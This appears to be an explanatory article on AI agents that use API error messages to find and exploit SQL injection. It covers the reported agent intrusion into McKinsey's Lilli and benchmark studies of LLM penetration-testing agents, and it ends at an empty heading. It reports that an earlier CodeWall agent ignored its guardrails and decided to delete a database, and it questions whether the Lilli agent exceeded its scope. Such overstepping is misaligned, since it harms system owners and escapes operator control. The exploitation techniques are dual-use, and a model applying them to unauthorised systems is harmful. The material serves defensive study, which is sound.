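# AI agents that use an API's error messages to find and exploit injection flaws

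## How error messages help an attacker

An injection attack makes a program run input as part of a command when it should have treated that input as data. The usual target is the database behind a website or an app. The attacker normally has to learn something first about software that outsiders cannot see, and an easy way to do this is to send a faulty request and read the error that comes back. For a long time, people read these errors themselves or used scanning tools that recognised a few fixed phrases. AI agents can now read them too. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, and reads the result before choosing the next one.

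### A booking service and its database

Harbour Rooms, an invented hotel-booking company, has a phone app. The app doesn't store the list of rooms, so when a customer searches for a room in Lisbon, it sends a request to the company's server and receives a structured reply with names and prices. The server accepts these requests through an application programming interface (API). Each kind of request goes to its own API address, called an endpoint. Harbour Rooms has one endpoint for searching, another for booking and another for cancelling.

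The endpoints rely on a database, which stores its contents in tables for rooms, guests and bookings. Each table has columns, such as city or price. To answer the Lisbon search, the server sends the database a query, a command written in SQL, to get the name and price from every row in the rooms table whose city column holds "Lisbon". An attacker tries to infer the schema, the structure hidden from the customer. It consists of the table and column names, the data types, the field names that the endpoint accepts and the shape of the query.

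The flaw appears when the server builds its query by pasting the customer's text into SQL. SQL uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. If the customer's "city" contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the city name and whatever follows as more SQL. The rest of the "city" can then be an instruction, such as one to return rows from the guests table. The query arrives as a single string, so the database cannot distinguish the part the customer wrote from the rest. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) attributes this whole class of flaw to mixing queries with user-supplied data.

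A parameterised query keeps the two apart. The server first sends the query with a gap where the city will go, and the database fixes its structure. Only then does the server send the value. Nothing in the value can move the boundaries any more: given a hostile "city", the database looks for a place with that long and peculiar name and finds none. As OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit for web security, explains, the method forces developers to define all the SQL first and pass in each value later. (It works for values; the names of tables and columns cannot go into the gap and need separate protection.)

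MySQL, a widely used database, has supported prepared statements, a defense against SQL injection, since 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. Developers still skip them or misapply them. *SQIRL* (Al Wahaibi, Foley and Maffeis, 2023) cites a count of more than four billion SQL injection attacks in 2020.

### What a reply gives away

An outside attacker does not know whether Harbour Rooms passes the city value to a database, what surrounds the value in the query, or what names the database uses. The API's replies can reveal these details in several ways.

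Verbose errors help an attacker most directly. Suppose the search endpoint receives a malformed city and returns the database's error text, including a table name and a fragment of the query. The attacker learns from that reply that the value reaches a database, which brand of database it is, and what surrounds the value in the query. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, adds that error messages often include exact software versions and the internal names of other systems, which help with later attacks. Error messages also mattered in the intrusion into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey.

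An attacker can learn from replies that contain no error text if the replies differ from one another. Web servers attach a numeric code to each reply. A 403 means the sender lacks permission, and a 404 means nothing exists at that address. If Harbour Rooms returns 403 for another customer's booking and 404 for a booking number that doesn't exist, anyone can try numbers in turn and list the real ones. Chandramouli and Butcher name response codes and error information as the two side channels that attackers exploit most. The difference can also be subtler, such as a shorter page or a missing line of text.

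An attacker can learn from response times even when every reply looks the same. The attacker injects an instruction that makes the database pause if some condition is true, so a late reply suggests that it is. MITRE's *CAPEC-7*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, lists such delays as a technique for servers that give no clear error messages.

GraphQL is a query language for APIs in which the sender names the fields it wants, and many GraphQL servers answer a misspelt name by suggesting the correct one. In an example from *Query configuration*, a page of Adobe's developer documentation, a request for "productz" returns an error suggesting "products". These suggestions help developers fix typos, but they also let an attacker collect real field names by sending near misses on purpose. Operators can switch off introspection, the GraphQL feature that lists the schema on request,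 but suggestions can still leak the schema, according to The Guild's *blockFieldSuggestions*, the documentation of a plugin that removes them.

In a blind injection, the reply shows neither data nor error text, so the attacker has to infer the result from differences in behaviour or timing. OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection* describes the typical target as an application that shows generic error messages but whose code is still vulnerable. The attacker asks the database true-or-false questions and works out the answers from how the application behaves. This is slow. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 26 letters, since 2⁵ = 32, so a ten-letter column name takes up to 50 requests, while a verbose error can reveal it in one. Measuring leakage in bits generalises this comparison. According to MITRE, blind injection also takes more skill than working backwards from database errors,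 but suppressing errors does not by itself prevent SQL injection, because the flaw is still there.

### The feedback loop

Whatever the channel, the attacker goes round the same loop of five steps. At Harbour Rooms it would run like this:

1. Observe. The attacker sends ordinary searches to learn what a normal reply looks like, then a slightly odd one, and notes what changed.
2. Guess. The attacker forms a hypothesis about the hidden query. Perhaps the city stands alone between quotation marks; perhaps it is one item in a list in brackets.
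3. Test. The next request is one for which a right guess and a wrong guess would produce different replies.
4. Interpret. The attacker decides which of the two came back. This can be harder than it sounds, since a slow reply may mean that an injected pause ran or that the network was busy.
5. Revise. The attacker keeps, narrows or drops the guess and chooses what to send next.

People have automated this loop in three different ways. A rule-based scanner sends prepared inputs and checks each reply against prepared patterns. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a program that receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error which actions earn high rewards. A language-model agent handles both the request and the reply as text.

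| Step | Scanner with fixed rules | Reinforcement-learning attacker | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Looks for known error phrases or compares two pages | Receives the reply in coded form, such as "empty" or "contains data" | Reads the reply itself |
| Guess | Takes the next input its rules supply | Picks the action with the highest learned value | Proposes a query structure and likely names |
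| Test | Sends that input with little or no change | Sends an input assembled from building blocks that its designers chose | Writes a request for this particular case |
| Interpret | Match or no match | A reward and a new coded state | Works out what the wording of the reply implies |
| Revise | Goes on to the next rule | Picks another action; learned values shift over many attempts | Adds the reply to its context and writes a new request |

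A scanner comparison by Al Wahaibi and colleagues shows the weakness of the fixed-rule approach. They built 30 small web pages with SQL injection flaws and tested two scanners, Arachni and Wapiti, with and without the database's error text on the page. With the text visible, Arachni found all 30 flaws and Wapiti found 21. Without it, neither found any. Other scanners rely on other signals. BurpSuite found 22 flaws when the pages showed query results and 17 when they didn't, while Sqlmap found 17 in both conditions.

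Because of the same dependence, Arachni missed a real flaw in an e-learning application with a search box. Arachni's input was designed to break the query and trigger an error, but the application showed an empty list of results and no error, so the scanner had nothing to match. Several competing scanners found the flaw from the search results. Hiding error text therefore stops some tools but has little effect on others.

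### Attackers that learned by trial and error

Before language-model agents, the main attempt to build an attacker that adapts to replies used reinforcement learning. *Simulating SQL Injection Vulnerability Exploitation Using Q-Learning Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Erdődi, Sommervoll and Zennaro, 2021) reduced the problem to a game. Each round used a new simulated website with a random database and one vulnerable input. The agent chose from 51 prepared inputs, and in every round one of them would win. After each request it learned only whether the reply was empty, contained data or contained the "flag", a marker that ends the round. The agent gained 10 points for winning and lost 1 for every other request.

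The method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(a, h) of the total future reward from taking action a after history h, where the history is the list of inputs tried so far and the replies to them. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(a, h) ← Q(a, h) + η [ r + γ max Q(a′, h′) − Q(a, h) ]

Here r is the reward just received and h′ is the new history. The term max Q(a′, h′) is the highest value the agent now expects from its next action. The factor γ (0.9 in the study) discounts later rewards, and η (0.1) sets how much each experience changes the estimate. An input that tends to lead towards the flag slowly gains value, even if it never captures the flag itself.

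Guessing blindly through the 51 inputs would take 25.5 attempts on average, while the trained agents needed between four and five. They learned to find out first which kind of quotation mark, if any, surrounds the value, which rules out two thirds of the inputs, and then to find the number of columns. A second version, which replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, did about as well and shrank the stored model from around a gigabyte to hundreds of kilobytes. However, it was more sensitive to training settings, and with one default setting, four of its ten agents failed to learn a reliable strategy.

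The result is fairly impressive as a demonstration that an attacker can discover the value of feedback by itself, but much less impressive as an attack. Erdődi and colleagues note that a trivial fixed plan would always finish within seven requests, and their table-based agents trained for a million rounds to beat it by a few requests. The game also left out most of what makes a real service hard to attack. The agent knew the table names and the general form of the solution in advance, it was given the vulnerable input, and error messages were hidden.

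SQIRL, the tool that Al Wahaibi and colleagues presented two years later, targeted real applications. A crawler first plants a unique marker in every input it can find, then searches the database's log for that marker to learn which inputs end up in a query. The agent then builds its own input by adding, removing or disguising one fragment at a time, so it isn't limited to a list of prewritten attacks. After each request it receives its last input, the SQL statement that the database logged as a result, and a single bit that records whether an error occurred. It has to get the syntax right and break out of the place meant for data, change what the query does (a harmless pause serves as proof), and get past any filter that alters the input. The agent loses a point for every request that falls short and earns a separate "curiosity" reward for reaching situations it has not met before. Four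 copies train in parallel and pool what they have learned every 20 rounds.

SQIRL found all 30 flaws in the benchmark, using about 25 requests per flaw, while Sqlmap averaged more than 2,200. SQIRL had trained on 20 of the 30, so its results on the other ten and on real software are better evidence. In 14 production applications, it found 33 flaws, 22 of them previously unknown, and raised no false alarms.

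The researchers also ran a version of SQIRL that chose its actions at random but could still read the database log. On the real applications, it found 32 of the 33 flaws, but it needed 475 requests per flaw, compared with 111 for the trained version. On the benchmark, which has more awkward filters, it found only 22 of 30. Learning therefore saved many requests and helped with the harder cases, but seeing what the database was doing accounted for most of the discoveries in real software.

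An outsider cannot see the log that SQIRL reads, which is why, according to Al Wahaibi and colleagues, SQIRL suits defenders and is no use to attackers of deployed sites. A verbose error that prints part of the failed query removes some of this protection, because it shows the outsider that an error occurred and what the statement looked like, both of which SQIRL took from the log.

*BertRLFuzzer* (2023) combined reinforcement learning with BERT, an early language model. On nine test websites, it took 54% less time to reach a first successful attack than the nearest competing tool. *RLAgent-GSSTI* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to template injection, in which the injected command runs in the software that assembles web pages.

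### What a language model adds

Erdődi and colleagues suggested that a more realistic attacker should handle raw web pages instead of coded replies, and injection that exploits error text. A language model can read both directly. The designers of the 2021 agent had to decide in advance that a reply meant one of three things, and a fixed-rule scanner needs a pattern for each error it recognises. A language model doesn't need preset meanings or patterns, because an error message is short technical prose. The model can usually make sense of a message it has never seen, including one that a developer at Harbour Rooms wrote last week.

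Language models also use error messages to correct queries in legitimate software. Companies use the models to turn questions in plain English into SQL, and the first query often fails. The SQL agent in *Chatting with your ERP* (2025), built for business databases, analyses the error message to find the cause, such as bad syntax, an unknown name or a wrongly joined table, and rewrites the query until the problem is fixed. A second agent checks the result, since a query can run without errors and still not match the user's question.

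The agent in *AutoLink* (2025) faces a problem closer to an attacker's, because it explores a database whose schema it does not fully know. When a query fails with the message that no column called "is_arrest" exists, the agent searches for a column that records arrest status under another name. An intruder can use an error to revise a guess in the same way, but lacks the agent's permission to search the schema and has to get the next clue from the next reply.

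The "is_arrest" guess also shows that a language model can guess likely column names. Programmers follow habits when they name things, and they often begin the name of a yes-or-no column with "is_". Models trained on large amounts of public code have learned these habits. At Harbour Rooms, an agent would try names like "guest_id" or "check_in" long before any random string. In blind injection, confirming a correct guess takes one answer, while spelling out a ten-letter name takes up to 50. This advantage did not exist in the 2021 game because all its ordinary tables and columns had numbers for names.

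Much of the loop then needs no special programming. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes an agent called CyberStrike that has no separate mechanism for learning from feedback. Each tool's results go back to the model, which works out the next step implicitly. CyberStrike keeps its last ten messages in full and a summary of everything older, so it can lose details of an early error that the summary omits. It can also look up notes on SQL injection.

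All of this depends on the agent noticing the signal. *CyberEvolver* (2026), on security agents that modify themselves between attempts, describes an exercise in which the vulnerable input was a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser sends with each request. The page never showed any query results. Its only feedback was a "Welcome back" greeting, which appeared when the injected condition was true and was missing when it was false. Agents usually look for flaws in web addresses and form fields, but this exercise had none there, and an agent that overlooked the greeting had no feedback. An agent running on the model Kimi-K2.5 solved the exercise in its second generation.

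## The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli platform

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as an AI assistant for its staff. Consultants use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents, and it handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a London start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at the platform without giving it a password. CodeWall claims that the agent used error messages to find a way in, and that within two hours it could read and change the entire production database. McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability, but most of the details come from CodeWall alone.

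### An endpoint that protected only the values

The main source is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, a post from 9 March 2026. The agent began by mapping what it could reach from the internet and found the API's publicly accessible documentation. The documentation described over 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of those 22 recorded users' searches in the database.

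The endpoint accepted requests in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. In a Harbour Rooms search, the field name might be "city" and the value "Lisbon". Lilli's server passed the values to the database safely, as parameters, but it copied the field names straight into the SQL.

CodeWall doesn't explain why the server did this, but there is a common reason. A command that adds a row to a table has to name the columns as well as supply the values. If every field has the same name as its column, a programmer can save work by building the list of columns from whatever field names the request contains. This works in normal use because the official app sends only the expected names. But anyone who writes their own request can replace a field name with other text, which then becomes part of the command.

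Parameters can't protect column names, so they would not have helped here. The usual fix is to accept only names from a fixed list. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, points in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* to a 2026 flaw in the publishing software Payload CMS as a sign that leaving column names unprotected is a plausible mistake.

### From an error message to live data

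The agent spotted the flaw when database errors repeated, word for word, the field names it had sent. An attacker can infer from such an error that the server let the names through to the database, and that probably nothing rewrote them on the way, since they came back unchanged. If the error was about an unrecognised name, the attacker can also infer that the database treated that name as part of the command.

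The echo was significant because it appeared in a database error about a name. An echo alone would have been weaker evidence, since databases also sometimes quote bad values, such as text where they expect a number, and a server can safely repeat an unknown field name in its own error. The agent still had only a hypothesis, which it had to test by changing the name and watching how the error changed.

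According to CodeWall, the agent then ran "fifteen blind iterations", and each error revealed a little more about the shape of the query, until live data started to come back. CodeWall hasn't published any of these requests or replies. An attacker in this position generally has to work out where the field name sits in the command, what surrounds it, and how to write the rest so that the database accepts it. The attacker also needs a way to get stored data into a reply. This last step is the hardest to reconstruct, because there is no obvious reason for an endpoint that records searches to return anyone else's data. The data may have come back inside the error text, or the agent may have found another way to retrieve it.

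The word "blind" doesn't fit this account, because CodeWall's agent was learning from error text at every step. CodeWall may have meant that the agent couldn't see the source code or the full query. Alternatively, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian suggests in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that the agent may have used errors to identify the flaw and then extracted data by blind or partly blind methods.

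The low number of iterations suggests that the agent got much of the information it needed from the error messages. Fifteen yes-or-no answers would reveal only three letters of a column name, and an agent that guessed whole names would still have to work out the structure of the query. But CodeWall doesn't define "iteration", and if each one included many requests, the low number is much weaker evidence.

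### Why the scanner missed the flaw

CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used web scanner, which didn't find the flaw. According to Kiledjian, this is because most security tools test the values in a request but not the field names. That is usually sensible, because many servers ignore or reject fields they don't recognise.

A scanner can easily use error text, as Arachni's benchmark results showed, but it won't trigger the error that would expose this flaw unless it changes field names. According to CodeWall, the agent had an advantage because it tried an unusual part of the request and recognised what the reply meant.

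A single failed scan is weak evidence, though. CodeWall hasn't published ZAP's settings, and a scanner can miss an endpoint that nobody has pointed it to. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey hasn't publicly confirmed this.

In the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that at least a year earlier, Lilli had been internal only, behind the company's private network and staff login. If that is right, outsiders couldn't have reached the flaw for part of those two years, although McKinsey's own scanners still could have.

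### What the agent could reach

CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It says the accounts cover every employee on the platform, but it puts McKinsey's workforce at just over 43,000. One Hacker News reader suggested that the 57,000 included former employees.

The list also includes 384,000 AI assistants, 94,000 workspaces and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches for its answers. The agent also combined the injection with a second flaw, in which a server returns a record without checking whether the requester is allowed to see it. At Harbour Rooms, this flaw would let one guest open another guest's booking by changing the booking number. According to CodeWall, the agent used it to read individual McKinsey employees' search histories.

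The safest reading of the figure for files is that the agent found 728,000 database entries describing them. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall's post calls the file names sensitive and mentions direct download addresses, but it doesn't report that the agent downloaded any files.

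Kiledjian raises a similar doubt about all the totals, which could be records that the agent retrieved or row counts that it inferred from information about the tables. Copying 46.5 million messages in two hours would require about 6,500 a second, which seems implausible through an injection flaw, while counting them could take a single query. CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope, which also suggests that the totals are mostly counts. The intrusion would still be serious in that case, because an intruder who can count a table's rows can often read them too.

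The database also held Lilli's system prompts, which are instructions for how the AI model should behave and what it should refuse. CodeWall reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model and says that the agent could have changed the prompts through the same flaw. An attacker could have altered the financial advice that consultants received, or removed restrictions on what Lilli would disclose, without changing Lilli's code.

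CodeWall doesn't report changing a prompt. Some write access is easy to believe, since the endpoint normally added searches to the database. But a program can have permission to write to one table and not another, and CodeWall has published nothing to show that its access included the prompts. Kiledjian takes the risk seriously but rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Whether a change leaves a trail depends on what the company's database records and whether anyone tracks prompt versions.

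### Two hours, then nine days

CodeWall dates both the discovery and the full attack to 28 February. By the end of that day, it had documented 27 findings. It emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of information security acknowledged the email and asked for detailed evidence. The same day, McKinsey closed the open endpoints, blocked public access to the API documentation and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

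The Financial Times' source dates the alert to the end of February, a day or so earlier than CodeWall does. Kiledjian is more concerned that publication came nine days after the discovery, which left little time to complete a forensic review, look for related flaws and check whether someone else had already used this one.

He also doubts the two-hour figure, because blind extraction is slow and CodeWall gives too little detail to support the claim. If the agent got most of its information from the error messages and mostly counted rows, two hours looks reasonable. Price told The Stack that the intrusion cost $20 in language model fees.

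The figure may also reflect how CodeWall runs its tests. In a podcast interview about later research, Sowash's *Hacking Jack & Jill* (2026), Price said CodeWall gives its agent "a two hour window". If CodeWall used the same limit for Lilli, any success would have come within two hours, so the figure would be of little use for comparing Lilli with other targets.

### What McKinsey confirmed

McKinsey acknowledged in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability related to Lilli, and said that it had fixed the issue within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

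A McKinsey spokesperson went slightly further, telling the technology news site The Register that the firm had fixed all the issues CodeWall identified, according to Consultancy.uk's *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files*. This supports CodeWall's claim that it found several real problems, but not its figures.

| Point | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
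| The flaw | SQL injection through field names, on an endpoint without a login | Confirms a vulnerability but doesn't describe it |
| The repair | Complete on 2 March | Confirms a fix within hours |
| Messages and accounts | 46.5 million messages and 57,000 accounts within reach | Gives no figures; found no evidence of access to client data |
| Files | 728,000 | A person close to the firm says the files were stored elsewhere and never at risk |
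| System prompts | The agent could have rewritten them | Doesn't mention them |
| Speed and autonomy | Two hours, with no human in the loop | Doesn't mention either |

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. CodeWall mostly describes what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been reached. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so it doesn't rule out that the agent read employee identifiers, which CodeWall says were the first live data to appear. But consultants use Lilli to discuss client work, so anyone who read many of the messages would probably have seen client information. McKinsey's finding therefore fits best with an agent that counted many records but read very few, provided McKinsey's logs were good enough to distinguish counting from reading.

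CodeWall has a commercial interest in a dramatic story. Its post ends with an invitation to potential customers, and Price described the later research as part of the company's marketing. In October SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cited the McKinsey intrusion as a demonstration of the product. This doesn't make the account false, but it is a reason to want a log of the requests and replies, which CodeWall hasn't published. Kiledjian notes that the post has no screenshots either. D'Angelo concludes that the public record supports the broad account of the incident but doesn't independently prove every row count or step.

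CodeWall's founder also told Hacker News readers that he wrote the post's introduction and summary, but that a language model wrote most of its factual content from the agent's findings. The public account is therefore largely one AI system's summary of another's report, which makes the missing log a bigger problem and might also explain the use of a loose term like "blind".

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to any serious errors, which makes the post slightly more credible. But McKinsey hasn't publicly endorsed the figures, and nobody has published the amendments.

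Later accounts add little independent support for CodeWall's claims. Wharton's web page *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats the figures and the absence of human intervention as facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* hedges with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", but the only report it lists is CodeWall's post.

### The part that people played

CodeWall's post lists "no human-in-the-loop" among the test's conditions. According to Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), Price made the broader claim to The Register that the agent had worked autonomously from the choice of target to the final report.

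The claim about the target is too strong, because a person set the criteria, a model suggested McKinsey, and people chose to go ahead. Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to identify high-profile organisations that had public guidelines for reporting security flaws and met a few other criteria. CodeWall's post gives McKinsey's disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli as the model's reasons for the suggestion. In the same post, CodeWall then writes, "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it".

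CodeWall chose its next consulting firm in much the same way. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, an agent flagged Boston Consulting Group as a priority, and CodeWall "agreed with the assessment" before starting the test. But Price himself thought of targeting the recruitment start-up Jack & Jill.

It is harder to tell whether anyone helped the agent during the two hours. Full autonomy is plausible, since Price told CIO.com for *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026) that the agent in the Jack & Jill test received no specific instructions beyond "hack this target". For Lilli, though, the only evidence of autonomy is CodeWall's word. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee, although he had spoken to CIO.com of experienced testers "on our team". If he was working alone, he is the only witness to whether he helped the agent.

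It is also unclear when the agent stopped. CodeWall told the Financial Times that it automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it discovered them. According to the post, however, the agent found the first employee identifier and then went on to measure the whole database and combine the injection with a second flaw. It may have stopped trying to access files but continued working on the database. The question matters because earlier versions of the agent had been reckless. Price told CIO.com that during development, the agent ignored its guardrails on internal test systems and once decided to delete an entire database. He said CodeWall has since added restrictions.

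Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit permission to test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed Lilli was in scope. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also calls the point debatable.

The coverage prompted a German security firm, SRLabs, to show that people could do something similar without an agent. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx examined another large company's AI assistant, whose developers had left a debugging feature on. A single malformed request produced an error page containing every API route, the system prompt and an administrator's password. With that password, the testers could read every conversation and change how the assistant behaved. They also found live login tokens that gave them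 access to the profiles of millions of employees.

SRLabs had to infer far less than CodeWall's agent did, because one error page revealed the password and there was no hidden query to reconstruct. The case makes CodeWall's account more believable, since it shows another company's AI assistant being compromised through ordinary mistakes and an overly detailed error message. It also makes the agent look less essential, because a skilled person could probably have exploited Lilli's flaw too. Without a comparison on the same target, CodeWall's test can't show how much faster or better the agent was.

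## Controlled tests of agents that attack web applications

In laboratory tests, unlike in the Lilli case, researchers can fully understand the flaw and run enough attempts to count the failures. In tests since 2024, language-model agents have become good at ordinary SQL injection. They succeed far less often when they can't try an attack, read the reply and revise. But none of the main studies varied only the error text, so it is still unknown how much the error messages alone help.

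### GPT-4 on 15 vulnerable websites

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024) tested ten language models against 15 vulnerabilities in sandboxed websites with working servers and databases. The GPT-4 agent could use a web browser, a command line and Python, and consult six public documents on web hacking. Nobody told it what kind of flaw to look for. Its prompt encouraged it to be creative, follow promising approaches to the end and try something new after a failure. Each attempt ended after ten minutes.

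The agent reached its goal, such as stealing private user data, on 11 of the 15 tasks within five attempts. Fang and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, because an intruder only has to get in once. Overall, 42.7% of the agent's attempts succeeded.

GPT-4 took 38 actions to carry out a union attack, in which the attacker makes the database append the results of a second query to those of the first, so that data from a hidden table appears in an ordinary reply. The attacker first has to learn how many columns the original query returns and how the other tables are organised, and remember both while writing the final request. GPT-4 averaged 44.3 actions when failed attempts were included, and succeeded in four of five trials. The simplest SQL injection took six actions and worked every time.

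GPT-3.5 completed only one SQL injection, and the eight open-source models exploited no flaws. Many of them couldn't use the tools properly. OpenChat 3.5 could, and it recognised the simple SQL injection flaw in all five trials but never exploited it. Fang and colleagues think it failed to use what it had learned from probing the website. If they are right, the model could probe for flaws but couldn't revise its attack based on the results. They based this explanation on examining the runs and didn't test it by changing the feedback.

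GPT-4 also needed more than good feedback. Without the documents and the detailed prompt, its success rate fell to 13%, even though the websites responded in the same way. In one of the SQL injections it completed, an important clue came from source code it could read rather than from an error message.

### Higher scores at lower cost

Later researchers have often used a benchmark from the security company XBOW. It consists of 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag that an attacker can reach only by exploiting a vulnerability. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) tested their system MAPTA with GPT-5 on all 104 applications. The agent received each application's web address and a short description, which sometimes contained a hint, but no source code.

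MAPTA found 80 of the 104 flags. Successful attempts took a median of 96 seconds and failed ones 509 seconds. All 104 attempts cost $21.38 in model fees, or about 27 cents per flag found. Fang and colleagues had estimated $9.81 per successful attack with GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different websites, but the drop in cost is too large to dismiss.

*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) tests a more specialised design on the same benchmark. David and Gervais let the model decide almost everything, while AWE gives it a separate procedure for each kind of flaw. For SQL injection, the agent uses database error messages and other signs to infer which database is running and how the hidden query is built, then tries variations that fit. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts to avoid repeating them.

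AWE found 54 flags with the less capable model Claude Sonnet 4 and ten minutes per target. About a third of its failures involved kinds of flaw that it wasn't designed to find. It solved all six ordinary SQL injection challenges, and across the benchmark it used 98% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than MAPTA. Jaswal and Baghel say the ten-minute limit matches MAPTA's, but David and Gervais report that one failed MAPTA attempt lasted almost 24 minutes, so the two totals don't come from equal conditions.

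### A score of zero for SQL injection

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. It screened 20 agents on three known flaws, then tested the best three on 80. The most successful combination, the OpenHands agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of the 80 flaws within three tries, but none of the SQL injection flaws.

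The task was very different, though. The agents received the source code of a vulnerable application and a description of its flaw. They had to install and start the application, find the faulty code and write a working attack. They often failed to install it. For the SQL injection cases, OpenHands got the application running only 8% of the time. The researchers also barred the agents from using a browser, which made it hard to log in.

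A smaller experiment in the same study tested how much login access mattered. On 12 SQL injection flaws, OpenHands triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no information about logging in. Because it could trigger two thirds of the flaws once logged in, the zero result mostly reflects trouble with installation and access, not a basic problem with SQL injection.

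An attacker at Harbour Rooms wouldn't have to install anything, because the company already runs the application. But the login result still applies, since CodeWall says its agent got into Lilli through an endpoint that needed no login. The study is less informative about error messages, because agents that can read the source code don't need an error to learn how a query is built.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

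When a test runs from start to finish, an agent that never finds the flaw gets no chance to show whether it could have exploited it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, therefore scored the two stages separately. In the first stage, the agent explored a target and had to name its flaw. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer and let it go on to the second stage, the attack itself. They calculated two rates:

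Recall = flaws correctly identified ÷ all targets

Functional success = flaws successfully exploited ÷ flaws attempted in the second stage

One study compared five open-source agents, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known flaws. Without extra help, the agents identified between 48% and 58% of the flaws. Hexstrike-AI, the best at exploitation, had a success rate of 66.0%, which rose to 90.0% when it was given a library of verified attack templates.

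The 90.0% result is for an agent that knew exactly which flaw it faced and also had worked examples of how to exploit such flaws. The 66.0% result is closer to what an agent achieves with accurate information about the target alone. Even without the worked examples, that information made a difference in 51 cases, in which an agent missed the flaw during exploration but exploited it after the researchers had named it.

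Error messages can supply some of the same information. An error that reveals the brand of database and its exact software version narrows the search for known flaws, and an agent that has identified the flaw is past the stage where these agents failed about half the time. We can only guess how much this helps in practice, because the researchers gave the agents the identity of the flaw, which an error rarely reveals. The result is also weak evidence about a flaw like Lilli's, which was specific to one company's code and had no public description or template.

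### What happens without the feedback loop

*AutoEG* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that feedback matters. Its system turns public information about a known flaw into reusable code that triggers the flaw. It then adapts the attack to a particular target by sending it, reading the server's reply and revising, up to three times. The researchers tested the system on 104 flaws with 660 separate goals, such as reading a protected file or getting table data through SQL injection.

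They then removed parts of the system. The table shows the share of goals achieved. The last column gives the results for a simple comparison method, in which the model writes an attack directly from the public information and rewrites it if it fails.

| Model | Full system | First attack only, no revision | Revision, but no reusable trigger code | Simple comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
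| Qwen-Plus | 87% | 42% | 60% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 14% | 55% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 14% | 52% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 72% | 35% | 39% | 11% |

When the system could not revise its attacks, success fell by about half for two of the models and by more than four fifths for the other two. A correct general understanding of the flaw was usually not enough, because each installation had its own paths, field names and restrictions. When the full system succeeded, it needed only 0.67 revisions on average, so one informative reply was often enough.

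In one example, a server rejected an uploaded file with a message listing the file types it accepted. The agent read the message and changed its next upload to match.

This experiment doesn't isolate the value of the server's reply, since the version without revision also lost its extra attempts. Some second attempts would succeed even if the agent learned nothing from the first. The last two columns give a better comparison, although Yang and colleagues don't use them this way. Both methods write the attack directly from public information and have a similar limit on retries, but the instructions for the simple method's revisions mention the failed attack and no server reply. The version that reads the server's replies succeeded on 39% to 60% of the goals, and the simple method on 7% to 16%.

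If the simple method worked without replies, most of that gap probably comes from reading them. However, the paper elsewhere describes its comparison methods more loosely as using feedback from execution, and the two versions also differ in their prompts and in how they divide the work. The replies included successful pages, refusals and status codes as well as error text, so although the result is good evidence that seeing replies helps, it shows little about the effect of any one part, such as error text.

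### When error text misleads the agent

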